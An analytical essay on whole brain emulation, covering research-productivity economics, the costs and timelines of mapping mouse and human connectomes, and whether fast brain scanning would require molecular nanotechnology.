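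Both arguments suggest a growing need for solutions, but emulation is not an obvious remedy in either case. Tainter's societies run short of resources to support their specialists, and computers running emulations would add another layer that needs a lot of resources. An emulated economist might design a better system of water rights, but farmers and politicians would still have to accept it. Neither argument gives an annual rate at which the need grows. The closest thing to a measurement comes from studies of research productivity, which appear to show Tainter's diminishing returns in a single activity.

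### Other ways to meet the need

The need for skilled thinking can change, and so can sources of it other than emulation. Jones has pointed to two forces that could offset falling research productivity. One is untapped talent, and For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes him asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. The other is AI that assists or replaces researchers, though a scenario without advanced AI allows only its narrower forms.

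Recruiting people from these groups could help a great deal, but each increase in research effort would offset rising difficulty for only a limited time. If recruitment tripled the world's research effort, the gain would cover about 21 years of rising difficulty at the 13-year rate. If people settled for 1 per cent growth, it would cover about 37 years, which might be long enough for emulation to arrive.

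Education and larger research budgets have the same limit, because schooling can't lengthen forever and no more than the whole workforce can do research. For Our Posterity reproduces a calculation in which temporary gains like these account for about 1.7 percentage points of the United States' 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s. When they run out, growth should slow unless something replaces them.

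Better tools are harder to assess. Researchers gained computers, databases and far better instruments during the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, but measured research productivity still fell. The estimate therefore already includes ordinary progress in tools, and only faster progress would change it. The Progress Forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that over most of history they have improved faster than the difficulty has grown. It treats the slowdown of the past 50 years as an aberration that rising difficulty only partly explains.

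Society could also accept slower growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the Bloom study, questions why exponential growth should be the benchmark. Someone whose income rises by the same amount every year is still getting richer, even though the growth rate is falling. With *β* at 3, equal yearly gains in productivity would require about twice today's research effort after 40 years, compared with 3.3 times for steady growth of 1 per cent.

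### Are ideas really harder to find?

Critics of the Bloom estimate mostly accept that research spending has risen while growth hasn't, but they dispute the explanation. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed US firms from 1977 to 2021 using confidential Census records. They found the same pattern, with real research spending up threefold and growth in sales per worker roughly flat. But they separated two quantities that the Bloom method combines, how much research firms need to produce an idea and how much growth they get from it.

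Fort and colleagues used patents to count ideas. Across all firms, patents per dollar of research rose from 1977 to 2017. When a firm increased its research spending by 10 per cent, its patents rose by about 2.6 per cent at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent at the end. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that link did not weaken. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. They suggest that some of this decline may reflect firms learning less from each other's ideas. Regulation and market structure can also hold growth back.

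Economists had earlier reported that patents per researcher were falling. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern among publicly traded firms, but those firms' share of US patenting fell from 63 to 55 per cent over the period, so they give an increasingly incomplete picture. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their own study is limited because patents cover only some ideas. If the ideas that matter most for growth are not patentable and are getting scarcer, patent counts would not show this, though the steady link between patents and growth makes this possibility somewhat less likely.

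These findings change what slow growth implies for emulation. If firms can still turn research into ideas, more researchers, emulated or human, would be worth having. But if something else is holding growth back, adding researchers may be an expensive way around a problem that better regulation could solve.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reached a similar conclusion for US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, finding that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s. They also asked why managers had not noticed and cut their research budgets if research productivity at private firms was falling by 8 to 10 per cent a year, as the Bloom estimates imply. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm may have to spend more on research just to keep up with its rivals.

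Rivalry is in fact central to their own explanation. They treat a firm's useful knowledge as a stock, *K*, that new research spending, *I*, adds to and obsolescence reduces at a yearly rate *δ*:

K(t+1) = I(t) + (1 − δ) K(t)

A firm that spends a constant amount *I* on research each year ends up with a research stock of *I/δ*, where *δ* is the annual obsolescence rate. At a rate of 10 per cent, the stock equals ten years' spending, and at 30 per cent, little more than three. Ando and colleagues infer that the rate has risen sharply because better research at one firm makes its rivals' products obsolete sooner. If so, employers could want ever more researchers while society gains much less than each employer does. Employers' willingness to pay for emulations would then overstate society's need for them.

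Another possible explanation is that research has drawn in people less suited to it. Fort and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who find that average productivity falls as more workers move from production into research, but that the effect is temporary. An emulation project could avoid this problem by copying the best researchers instead of recruiting less able ones.

Measures of scientific novelty don't settle the matter. One citation index measures how disruptive papers are, meaning how likely they are to turn their field in a new direction. By this index, the average paper became about 90 per cent less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, but several groups dispute the index. *Below the Surface* also reports that large fields are slow to take up new ideas and that small teams produce more of the disruptive work. Adding many emulated scientists might make large fields even slower to take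 up new ideas. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), there are at least five measures of research productivity, and they don't rise and fall together.

A 13-year doubling is a reasonable summary of the past, but it is too fast to use as a forecast without checking it against other figures. The threefold rise over about 40 years that Fort and colleagues report is a doubling roughly every 25 years, close to the 23 years that Jones's equation gives for growth of 1 per cent. The two figures measure effort differently, so the match is only approximate, but both imply that the need grows by about 3 per cent a year.

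### Three deadlines

Whether emulation would arrive "in time" depends on what it is needed for, such as keeping the economy growing, getting through a specific crisis, or staying ahead of machines that are also improving.

For economic growth, a late arrival does less harm than the 13-year figure suggests. Suppose useful emulations first appear 40 years from now and human research effort stays at today's level until then. With *β* at 3 and growth starting at 1 per cent, growth would fall to about 0.45 per cent by then under Jones's equation. Restoring it to 1 per cent would take 2.2 times today's research effort. Emulations would have to do 1.2 times as much research as everyone does now, or 1.3 times if the human research workforce had shrunk by 1 per cent a year. If the effort needed doubled every 13 years, it would instead be more than eight times today's level after 40 years.

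The requirement is smaller because ideas get harder to find only as people find them, so slow growth leaves more of the easier ones for later. The delay would still lower productivity, which after 40 years would be 30 per cent above today's instead of 49 per cent. To keep growth at 1 per cent from then on, with human effort still constant, the emulations' research output would have to grow by about 5.5 per cent a year at first, falling towards 3 per cent as they came to do most of the research. The number of copies needed depends on how much work each can do and how much they duplicate each other's work, and there is no estimate of *λ* for large numbers of copies of the same researcher.

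A crisis requires a certain amount of skilled work by a certain date. The nanotechnology war that worried Yudkowsky in 1999 would have been a crisis of this kind, as would an epidemic or a run of failed harvests. The less warning there is, the faster the number of emulated workers has to grow. In the earlier invented example, there is a shortage of a million workers and enough hardware to run 100 copies at the start. Filling the shortage in 30 years would require the number of copies to grow by 36 per cent a year, and filling it in ten would require the number to multiply by 2.5 every year. There is no general figure for the growth needed, because nobody knows which crises are coming or how much of the work in them would be thinking. In an epidemic, for example, an emulated virologist could help to design a vaccine, but the clinical trial would still take months.

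To compete with advanced AI, emulations would have to improve as fast as AI does, even if society's own needs grew slowly. Research productivity can't be used to estimate how fast that would be. This deadline applies only where governments are holding AI back, and there is no reliable estimate of how long they could do so.

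## How fast a human brain could be scanned

No laboratory has yet mapped every connection in a mammal's brain. The largest complete brain maps are of fruit flies. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented the newest, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male. The map took about four years to build, according to *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* (The New Indian Express).

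A fruit fly's brain has a volume of 0.0175 cubic millimetres. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) gives figures of about 500 for a mouse and 1,200,000 for a human, so a human brain is nearly 70 million times the size of a fly's. At that scale, an emulation project would need faster machines, many more of them, and far less human labour per neuron.

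### From tissue to connectome

The older method uses electron microscopes. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, then soak it in heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible in the images. The metal has to spread evenly through the tissue, and *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 proposal for a mouse connectome, lists achieving this across nearly a cubic centimetre as one of the hurdles. A human brain is more than a thousand times bigger, so technicians would probably have to cut it into blocks before staining it.

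A cutting machine then shaves the tissue into slices about 30 nanometres thick. A lost or torn slice interrupts every neuron that ran through it. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) reported that nobody had traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions. A mouse brain contains about 500 cubes of that size.

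Imaging is mostly automatic, though people still load the samples and keep the machines working. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for an earlier fly connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), and some newer microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once.

Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one image to the next. The male fly's tissue was in separate blocks, with small gaps where the blocks met. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, a generative model filled in the gaps so that later programs didn't have to account for them. Another model then traced the cells.

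In the last step, proofreaders look for split errors, where the software has broken one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it has joined two separate neurons. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has many more branches. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (April 2026), Januszewski and Rieger still called human proofreading the most time-consuming step and described whole mammal brains as "far out of reach". In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues also identify proofreading as the bottleneck and propose software that would learn to do part of it.

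Expansion microscopy, the method in davidad's plan, enlarges the tissue instead of cutting it into 30-nanometre slices, although a large brain still has to be cut into blocks. Once the tissue is in its gel, technicians loosen its proteins with heat or chemicals so that it can stretch, then add water to make it swell. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details smaller than about 200 nanometres, but if the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, the same microscope can make out details of roughly 15 to 20 nanometres in the original brain.

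Light microscopes also show colour, so technicians can attach fluorescent dyes to chosen proteins to see which kinds of receptor sit at a synapse. Electron microscopes mostly miss this information. Tracing and proofreading follow as before. Much of the handling is manual, though robots could do a good deal of it.

### What it costs to map a neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on flies and larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. For rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Schons calculates that the full price would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human to map a whole brain for roughly a billion dollars.

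Cutting the cost from $100 to $0.01 per neuron would be a 10,000-fold reduction. The cost fell about 165-fold in the roughly four decades after the worm map, and at that average pace another 10,000-fold drop would take about 70 years. Progress could be faster. A chart in the summary of the State of Brain Emulation Report shows the cost falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. But a human map would still cost $86 billion at that price, and the chart's trend line is based mostly on animals whose neurons are small and easy to trace.

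In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published an estimate for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, it put imaging at $200–300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading at another $7–21 billion. The project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. That is about three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, which looks optimistic beside Schons's 40 hours.

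*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) attributed more than 95 per cent of the cost to proofreading. That is right for the top of Wellcome's range, but the share is about 90 per cent at the bottom, so buying more microscopes would hardly have changed the total in either case.

The largest mouse dataset, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, covers one cubic millimetre and about 120,000 neurons. By September 2024 proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections to it, but Payne and colleagues count only about 1,500 neurons, or roughly one in 80, that people had traced thoroughly by then.

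### What has changed since 2023

To reduce proofreading, Google's PATHFINDER software joins short segments of neurons in different ways and scores each result by how much it looks like a real neuron. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold and allows proofreading of 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

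If that means an hour of a person's time, a whole mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. A separate Google result implies a similar total. Januszewski and Rieger reduced PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4 per cent by training it on artificial neurons as well as real ones, which they say would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the time saved is proportional to the reduction in errors, the whole brain would take about 3,600 person-years.

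At the cost per person-year implied by Wellcome's figures, this would cut the cost of proofreading a mouse brain from $7–21 billion to $250–750 million. Schons thinks a project could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Proofreading alone would still cost several times that, so his estimate depends on further automation.

He expects some of it from E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation that labels neurons so that software can tell them apart. Its method, PRISM, uses 18 artificial proteins. Researchers put the gene for each protein into a virus and inject the mixture into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron takes up a random few of the viruses and fills with the matching proteins. Eighteen proteins allow 262,143 (2^18 − 1) combinations, and each combination works as a barcode.

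The researchers then expand the tissue five-fold and stain it in seven rounds, imaging it after each one. In the pilot, 80 per cent of the cells had a unique barcode. Payne and colleagues found that, using the barcodes, software could follow a labelled neuron eight times as far before making a mistake. The software could also recognise the same neuron on the other side of a gap, which would help with torn slices or tissue cut into blocks.

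The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres of tissue, and its eight-fold gain applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled. Payne hoped to increase the volume tenfold each year, which would take the method from the pilot to a whole mouse brain in a little under five years. Neurons have to make the proteins while the brain is alive, so a volunteer to be emulated would need virus injections throughout the brain some time before the scan.

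LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) does not use barcodes. In *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) showed that expansion microscopy can be sharp enough to trace all the neurons in a sample, including those with no genetic label. They expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold and distinguished details of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth. Researchers still traced neurons by hand to train the software, then corrected its output and trained it again, according to an account on preLights, a site where scientists review new papers.

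A method called Connectome-seq might avoid tracing. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes how researchers gave each neuron an RNA barcode that travels to its synapses, separated the synapses from the tissue, and read which barcodes occurred together. This maps connections by gene sequencing, which is cheap and fast. So far it has mapped just over 1,000 mouse neurons. A list of connected pairs also leaves out cell shapes and synapse sizes, which a modeler would probably need.

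The main public effort to map a mouse brain is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects. One of them, led by Harvard, aims to map 10 cubic millimetres in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. NIH's *A Center for High-throughput Integrative Mouse Connectomics* (2024) notes that mapping the whole brain, which is 50 times larger, would require advances in staining, imaging and analysis. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH funding priorities seem to have affected the Harvard project in early 2025, but that the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support.

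The Allen Institute leads a second project, which aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres with two 91-beam electron microscopes. The project runs until August 2028, according to NIH's *Center for a pipeline of high throughput integrated volumetric electron microscopy* (2024). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. According to *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, NIH is still inviting proposals for new projects in the programme, due by July 2026 and February 2027, and anticipates ten years of work in all.

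Other recent funding is on a similar scale. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a five-year, $19 million project to build a shared imaging centre (NEPM, *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub*, 2026). The project's pilot studies include shark eyes and single-celled organisms. These sums can pay for better methods and larger samples, but a human scan would cost at least a hundred times as much.

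### Counting microscope-years

The 2026 memo estimates that scanning a human brain at LICONN's speed would take about 900,000 microscope-years, where a microscope-year is the output of one microscope running for a year. LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of original tissue in 6.5 hours, so one microscope running without a break would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. The estimate takes the volume of a human brain as 1,200,000 cubic millimetres.

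LICONN used a standard microscope, not designed for speed, that recorded about 17 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second. ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope from the Allen Institute, records 946 million, 56 times as many. If a project could image LICONN's samples at that speed, the total for scanning a human brain would fall to about 16,000 microscope-years, or 3,200 microscopes running for five years.

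Nobody has yet combined ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. ExA-SPIM is fast partly because it takes a coarser picture. Zanichelli and colleagues give its resolution as 250 nanometres across the image in tissue expanded four-fold. By simple division, 16-fold expansion would improve that to about 62 nanometres, still three times as coarse as LICONN. A lens now in development should reach 50 to 150 nanometres, which they describe as close to what tracing requires. The figure of 16,000 remains a target until someone builds a lens that is both fast enough and sharp enough.

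For a similar volume of tissue, davidad assumed much slower imaging. His plan uses 600,000 microscopes for ten years each, or 6 million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the memo's lower figure.

The memo's estimate for electron microscopy starts from 20 machines scanning a mouse brain in about four years, or 80 microscope-years. This figure is a projection, since no whole mouse connectome exists, though the memo describes the scan as if it had already happened. Scaling it up 2,400 times for a human brain gives about 190,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would take 40 to 50 machines five years, which scales to 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

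### Four billion dollars or a hundred billion

An optimised human scan would cost about $4 billion by the memo's estimate, which is roughly the price of the microscopes alone (16,000 at $250,000 each). A project willing to wait five years could buy 3,200 microscopes for $800 million, if each one lasted that long.

Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human map by a different method. He expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars once software does nearly all the proofreading, and multiplies by 1,000 for a human. Later maps would cost tens of billions, because the project would already own its microscopes. His figure uses today's prices and includes tissue processing, storage and computing.

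Most of the difference comes from the faster optics. Without them, the memo's method would require 900,000 microscope-years. At $300,000 per microscope and a working life of five years, the microscopes alone would cost $54 billion, which is much closer to Schons's total. The memo's own estimate for a human scan by electron microscopy is also about $100 billion. The memo and Schons therefore broadly agree on what a scan would cost with existing equipment, and the $4 billion estimate assumes that a new kind of microscope works.

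Schons's factor of 1,000 is rounded. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, which would more than double his estimate. But he expects the first human emulation, including the modeling, to cost tens of billions, which is less than his price for the map alone. He presumably expects the price of mapping to fall before anyone tries it.

Both estimates leave out proofreading, which could cost much more than either total. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, a human brain would need about 18 billion hours of it. The memo's figure is 300 billion hours, based on the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on a fragment of human cortex. But even 18 billion hours is 9 million person-years, which would cost at least $600 billion at Wellcome's implied rates. A human brain could therefore be scanned for $4 billion or $100 billion only if the software's output needed almost no correction. For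 proofreading to cost $1 billion, it would have to become at least 600 times more efficient than it is with PATHFINDER. Narrow AI tools might achieve this, and Schons says many experts expect them to solve proofreading soon, but nobody has shown it on a whole mammal brain.

### What more money can speed up

Imaging is the easiest step to speed up, because each block of tissue can go to a different microscope. Computers can also trace many blocks at once and join the results later. Wellcome expects only a handful of centres to image a mouse brain, but thinks many more could share the software stages.

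Technicians can also prepare the tissue in parallel, but this takes a lot of labour. The memo's plan divides a human brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block needs 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, depending on how many times it is stained, so the whole brain would take 1.8 to 3 million hours. About 900 to 1,500 full-time staff could do that in a year, which is no more than a large factory employs. Each extra round of staining also requires imaging all the tissue again, so a project that needed seven rounds at full resolution would need seven times as many microscope-years as one that needed only one.

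The memo's appendix allows four to five days to process each block. That includes only 6.5 hours for imaging, which was the time for a sample a thousand times smaller. With the faster optics, a cubic millimetre would take about five days to image, so each block would need nine or ten days. This doesn't change the number of microscopes needed, but more blocks would be waiting at any time, and technicians would have to keep the swollen gel stable for longer.

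The memo estimates that the chemistry takes at least several weeks, however many staff and machines a project has, because gels take hours to set and antibodies take hours to soak in. That adds little to a scan that takes a year.

Reliability at this scale may be a bigger problem. If one block in a thousand failed, the finished map would have 1,200 holes of a cubic millimetre each, which could not be rescanned because the process would have destroyed the brain. The software would also have to match neurons across the cut faces of 1.2 million blocks. The memo reports finding no good public estimate of what that would cost.

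The images would also be hard to store. Sixteen thousand microscopes recording 946 million voxels a second, at two bytes per voxel, would produce about 30 terabytes a second, and the full scan would fill about a billion terabytes. The memo assumes 100-fold compression, after which a year of cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion, or the project could buy its own hardware for $100–500 million. Zanichelli and colleagues cite software that compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without harming the tracing, so the assumption is reasonable, though a project using coloured light-microscope images would have to test it again. The project would have to compress the images as they arrive, so it could not recover any important detail that the compression discarded.

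The microscopes would also take time to build. According to the memo, manufacturers make a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds each year. At 300 a year, 16,000 would take more than 50 years. If output doubled every year from that level, the total would pass 16,000 in the sixth year. Each microscope is fairly simple, consisting of a laser, a camera, lenses and a moving stage, and by the memo's estimate 500 to 2,000 workers could build them all. Parts are more likely than labour to be the constraint, because makers of specialised cameras and lenses would also have to expand, for a customer that might buy only once.

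Manufacturers won't expand for a design researchers are still changing, and researchers can't settle the design until they know what a scan has to capture. Extra money helps least here. A scan might have too little resolution in one region, or miss a protein that matters, and the project might find out only after destroying the brain. Schons points out that the work involves dozens of interdependent steps and skills that take years of practice. The team now mapping a larval zebrafish needed hundreds of attempts to record a fish's brain activity and then scan the same brain.

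A project would therefore have to practise on animals. With the faster optics, imaging a mouse brain would take only about seven microscope-years, but learning from the scan would be slow. To check that the scan has captured enough, researchers would have to build a model from it and compare the model's behaviour with that of a living mouse over days or weeks. If the model failed, they would have to work out whether the scan or the modelling was at fault, change the method and start again with another mouse. Two months per round is optimistic even with superhuman AI to design the experiments, according to the memo. Human researchers would take longer, and they could not safely order thousands of microscopes until the trials had succeeded.

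## Whether fast scanning needs nanotechnology

"Molecular scanning" can mean labeling chosen molecules in dead tissue and finding them with a microscope, which many laboratories already do. It can also mean using machines about the size of large molecules to take a brain apart, or to spread through a living one and observe it from inside. Nobody has built such a machine, and doing so would require molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build or inspect things atom by atom or molecule by molecule. If emulation has to wait for these machines, buying more microscopes won't bring it much closer.

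### How many molecules a microscope can label

Most labels are antibodies, proteins that each carry a dye and stick to one kind of target. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expansion microscopy can detect four to six kinds of molecule in one imaging pass, and up to 20 if technicians stain the tissue repeatedly. Electron microscopes can detect only one or two kinds in each slice.

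Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels, not just twenty. At five labels per pass, 200 would take 40 passes over the whole brain. The memo's optimistic estimate for a single pass is 16,000 microscope-years and $4 billion, so 40 passes would take 640,000 microscope-years and cost $160 billion. A project could avoid most of these passes if it could predict the remaining molecules from the few it had labelled, or from the shape of each cell, as davidad's X-ray option would have to.

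### Machines that would read a brain

In *The Molecular Repair of the Brain* (1994), Ralph Merkle, who also wrote the 1989 analysis of brain mapping, imagined machines that would divide a frozen brain into smaller and smaller pieces and record the molecules in each. He wanted to revive people frozen after death, but the recordings would also serve as a scan.

Eric Drexler, the engineer who developed the idea of molecular nanotechnology, calculated how fast its machines might work. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) lists his figures, including more than a million operations a second for each device and a kilogram of product in under three hours. These figures are for building things from known ingredients, and dismantling a brain could well be slower. A brain contains roughly 10^26 atoms, so if each device removed a million a second, about 3 trillion devices could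 dismantle it in a year.

Such a scan would produce far too much data to keep. Recording the type and position of every atom, at 100 bits each, would take about 10^27 bytes, a million times the memo's figure for a microscope scan. The machines would have to discard nearly all of it during the scan, so someone would first have to decide which details matter, as with a microscope scan.

Observing a living brain would need a different design. Robert Freitas, a theorist of medical nanotechnology, has proposed placing sensors about two thousandths of a millimetre apart and connecting them with optical fibres. At that spacing, a human brain would hold about 150 trillion sensors. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, carry 10^18 bits a second and give off 4 to 6 watts of heat, compared with about 20 watts for the brain.

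Leitl (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought that between a million and a billion machines inside the skull could gradually upload a living brain. Even with a billion, each machine would have to handle about 170,000 synapses in a cube of tissue a tenth of a millimetre across. The gaps between brain cells are only tens of nanometres wide, so a machine would have to be extremely small or push the cells aside.

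The memo expresses doubt that nanomachines could get the data out, though its author admits to not having looked into it very hard. A scan has to extract about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of wiring data, and the author knows of no physical channel that could carry so much out of a living brain without damaging it. But the amount of data doesn't settle the question, because the required rate depends on how long the scan takes. Over a year, two petabytes is about 500 megabits a second, which a good home internet connection can carry. Over a day, it is about 200 gigabits a second.

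A scan that took a year would have a different problem, because a living brain changes its wiring over days and weeks. The machines' record of the first synapses would be somewhat out of date by the time they read the last. Dismantling a frozen brain avoids both problems, because nothing in it changes and the machines can damage it as much as they need to.

### Forecasts from 1998 and 1999

In April 1998 Tony Csoka asked the Extropians mailing list whether nanotechnology or uploading would come first. Clemmensen (1998), in *Uploading and Nanotech*, thought nanotechnology was much easier because Drexler had already described it in detail and sketched a way to reach it through chemistry. Uploading would need far more computing power and major advances in neurophysiology, and many of the methods the list had discussed used nanotechnology to read the brain. But Clemmensen thought that if a superintelligence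 emerged suddenly from the internet, it might develop both so quickly that they would seem to arrive together.

By July 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky had put dates on the sequence, which Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, quoted:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 |
| Greater-than-human AI | 2020 |
| Uploading becomes possible | 2040 |
| Uploading reaches the average person | 2060 |

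Clark thought uploading would be "pretty straightforward" once nanotechnology existed. He also saw no reason ordinary people should have to wait 20 years for it, since children were already getting computers as powerful as the supercomputers that only government agencies could once afford. Leitl disagreed about uploading. He thought it would be much easier to breed a superhuman AI from scratch, by a process like evolution, than to make an upload. Such an AI would find uploading trivial, he added, but would probably have no interest in doing it for us.

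den Otter, who wanted to develop uploading before AI, objected to the 25 years between nanotechnology and uploading. Yudkowsky had written elsewhere that almost everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. If so, den Otter argued, uploading could be ready by about 2020, at the same time as the AI.

Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* that den Otter had overlooked the letters "CRNS" after each date. Yudkowsky didn't spell them out, but they appear to stand for "current rate, no singularity". A CRNS date assumes that technology keeps advancing at its present pace and that no superintelligence speeds it up. His uploading dates therefore left out nanotechnology, even though he expected it in 2015. For a world with nanotechnology, he used a second timescale, NRNS, on which uploading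 would take four years.

Adding those four years to 2015 gives 2019, a year before his date for AI. So by Yudkowsky's own figures, den Otter's plan could have worked if nanotechnology arrived on schedule and people survived it. Yudkowsky didn't think they would. Counting from the same date, he expected nanotechnological weapons after three months, and he thought nobody would ever build a defence against military ones.

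den Otter had also checked the source of the 2040 date. Yudkowsky had attributed it to Merkle's 1989 paper, but Merkle's conclusion was that the technology of the next 10 to 20 years, with a budget of about a billion dollars, could determine the structure of a human brain. Yudkowsky conceded the point. He noted that Merkle was describing a wiring diagram rather than an upload, and said he remembered seeing 2040 somewhere else but couldn't find it. That leaves the date without a source.

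Yudkowsky was wrong about the two earliest dates, since nobody had built an assembler by 2015 or a greater-than-human AI by 2020. Merkle was also too optimistic, because there is still no wiring diagram of a human brain. Clark (2026) wrote in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades* that he had realised about four years earlier that AI would beat nanotechnology.

Kurzweil made a similar forecast in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He accepted a critic's estimate that self-replicating nanomachines were 100 years away at the current rate of progress, but argued that the rate doubles every decade, so the work would take only 25 years. If the rate doubled steadily, it would take about 30 years, until around 2031.

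### The argument for probes in living brains

Eth (2017) argued in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale neural probes. Large numbers of these devices, which have not yet been developed, would work in parallel to record what happens inside and between cells in a living brain.

Eth begins by noting that much of the brain's information processing happens within cells. Neurons compute in their branches as well as their cell bodies. They use about ten common chemical messengers and some 200 less common ones, and they can influence each other without a synapse, through electric fields or drifting chemicals. Synapses come in many types and process signals as well as passing them on. Glia, brain cells that scientists long ignored because they don't fire electrical impulses, can also affect signaling between neurons. Most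 of these discoveries surprised scientists, and Eth expects more surprises.

A microscope scan of dead tissue shows structure but no activity. Other methods record activity, but MRI is too coarse to show single cells, and fine electrodes can follow only a few cells at a time. Eth concludes that nanoscale probes are the only foreseeable way to observe a working brain's chemistry in enough detail and in enough places.

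Sandberg and Bostrom would instead combine automated scans of dead brains with experiments on neurons in dishes, using each model to choose the next experiment until the models were good enough. Eth doubts this would work, because living systems can behave quite differently in a dish. The 2026 memo also relies on dish experiments and acknowledges that they may not reproduce natural brain activity.

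Even if Eth is right, a fast scan may not need nanotechnology. Eth's argument is about what researchers must learn before they can use a scan. They could use probes to learn how synapses behave in animals, or in small regions of a few people's brains, and then scan the volunteer's dead brain with microscopes. The probes would be much simpler than an assembler, and engineers might make them without placing individual atoms. In this plan, nanotechnology would be a research tool, and the speed of the scan would still depend on the number of microscopes.

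Researchers could test Eth's claim on small animals. Light microscopes can record living neurons, but in most animals they reach only about a millimetre into the brain because the tissue scatters light. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) adds that faster recording means a smaller image, and capturing more of the brain means less detail. It describes a faithful record as increasingly plausible for brains of under a million neurons, such as those of flies and small fish, and estimates that a project on that scale would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

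If a fly emulation built from such recordings learned and behaved like a living fly, Eth's claim would look much weaker. If it failed even with very good data, the missing detail might be the subcellular chemistry that Eth describes. A success wouldn't settle the question for humans, because nobody can record a whole human brain this way.

### Molecular nanotechnology in 2026

Researchers are trying to reach molecular nanotechnology by two routes. The "soft" route starts with proteins or DNA, which can fold or assemble themselves into machinery. The "hard" route uses very fine microscope probes to place atoms directly. In May 2026 Clark announced what he considered the biggest advance in decades, which came from the hard route.

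The paper that impressed him was *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The team works at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, and their co-authors include Merkle and Freitas. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally detects the atoms on a surface by measuring a tiny current between the surface and a sharp tip. They inverted this arrangement by placing upright molecules on a silicon surface and lowering a flat silicon chip over them. Each molecule serves as a tip for viewing the chip and as a tool for adding carbon to it.

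The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a place where carbon can bond. They then raise the voltage to knock an iodine atom off the tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they move the chip closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonds to the silicon, then pull back. The bond inside the tool breaks and the carbon pair stays on the chip. They use a fresh tool molecule for the next pair because this one has lost its carbon.

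Cowie and colleagues placed a single pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Their success rate was 84 per cent for the hardest step, which extended a second carbon chain beside an existing one. The largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. They worked in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

A success rate of 93 per cent is far too low for building machines, though impressive for a single step. A run of nine such steps would succeed only about half the time. Unless the builders could find and repair their mistakes, they would need a failure rate of about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error.

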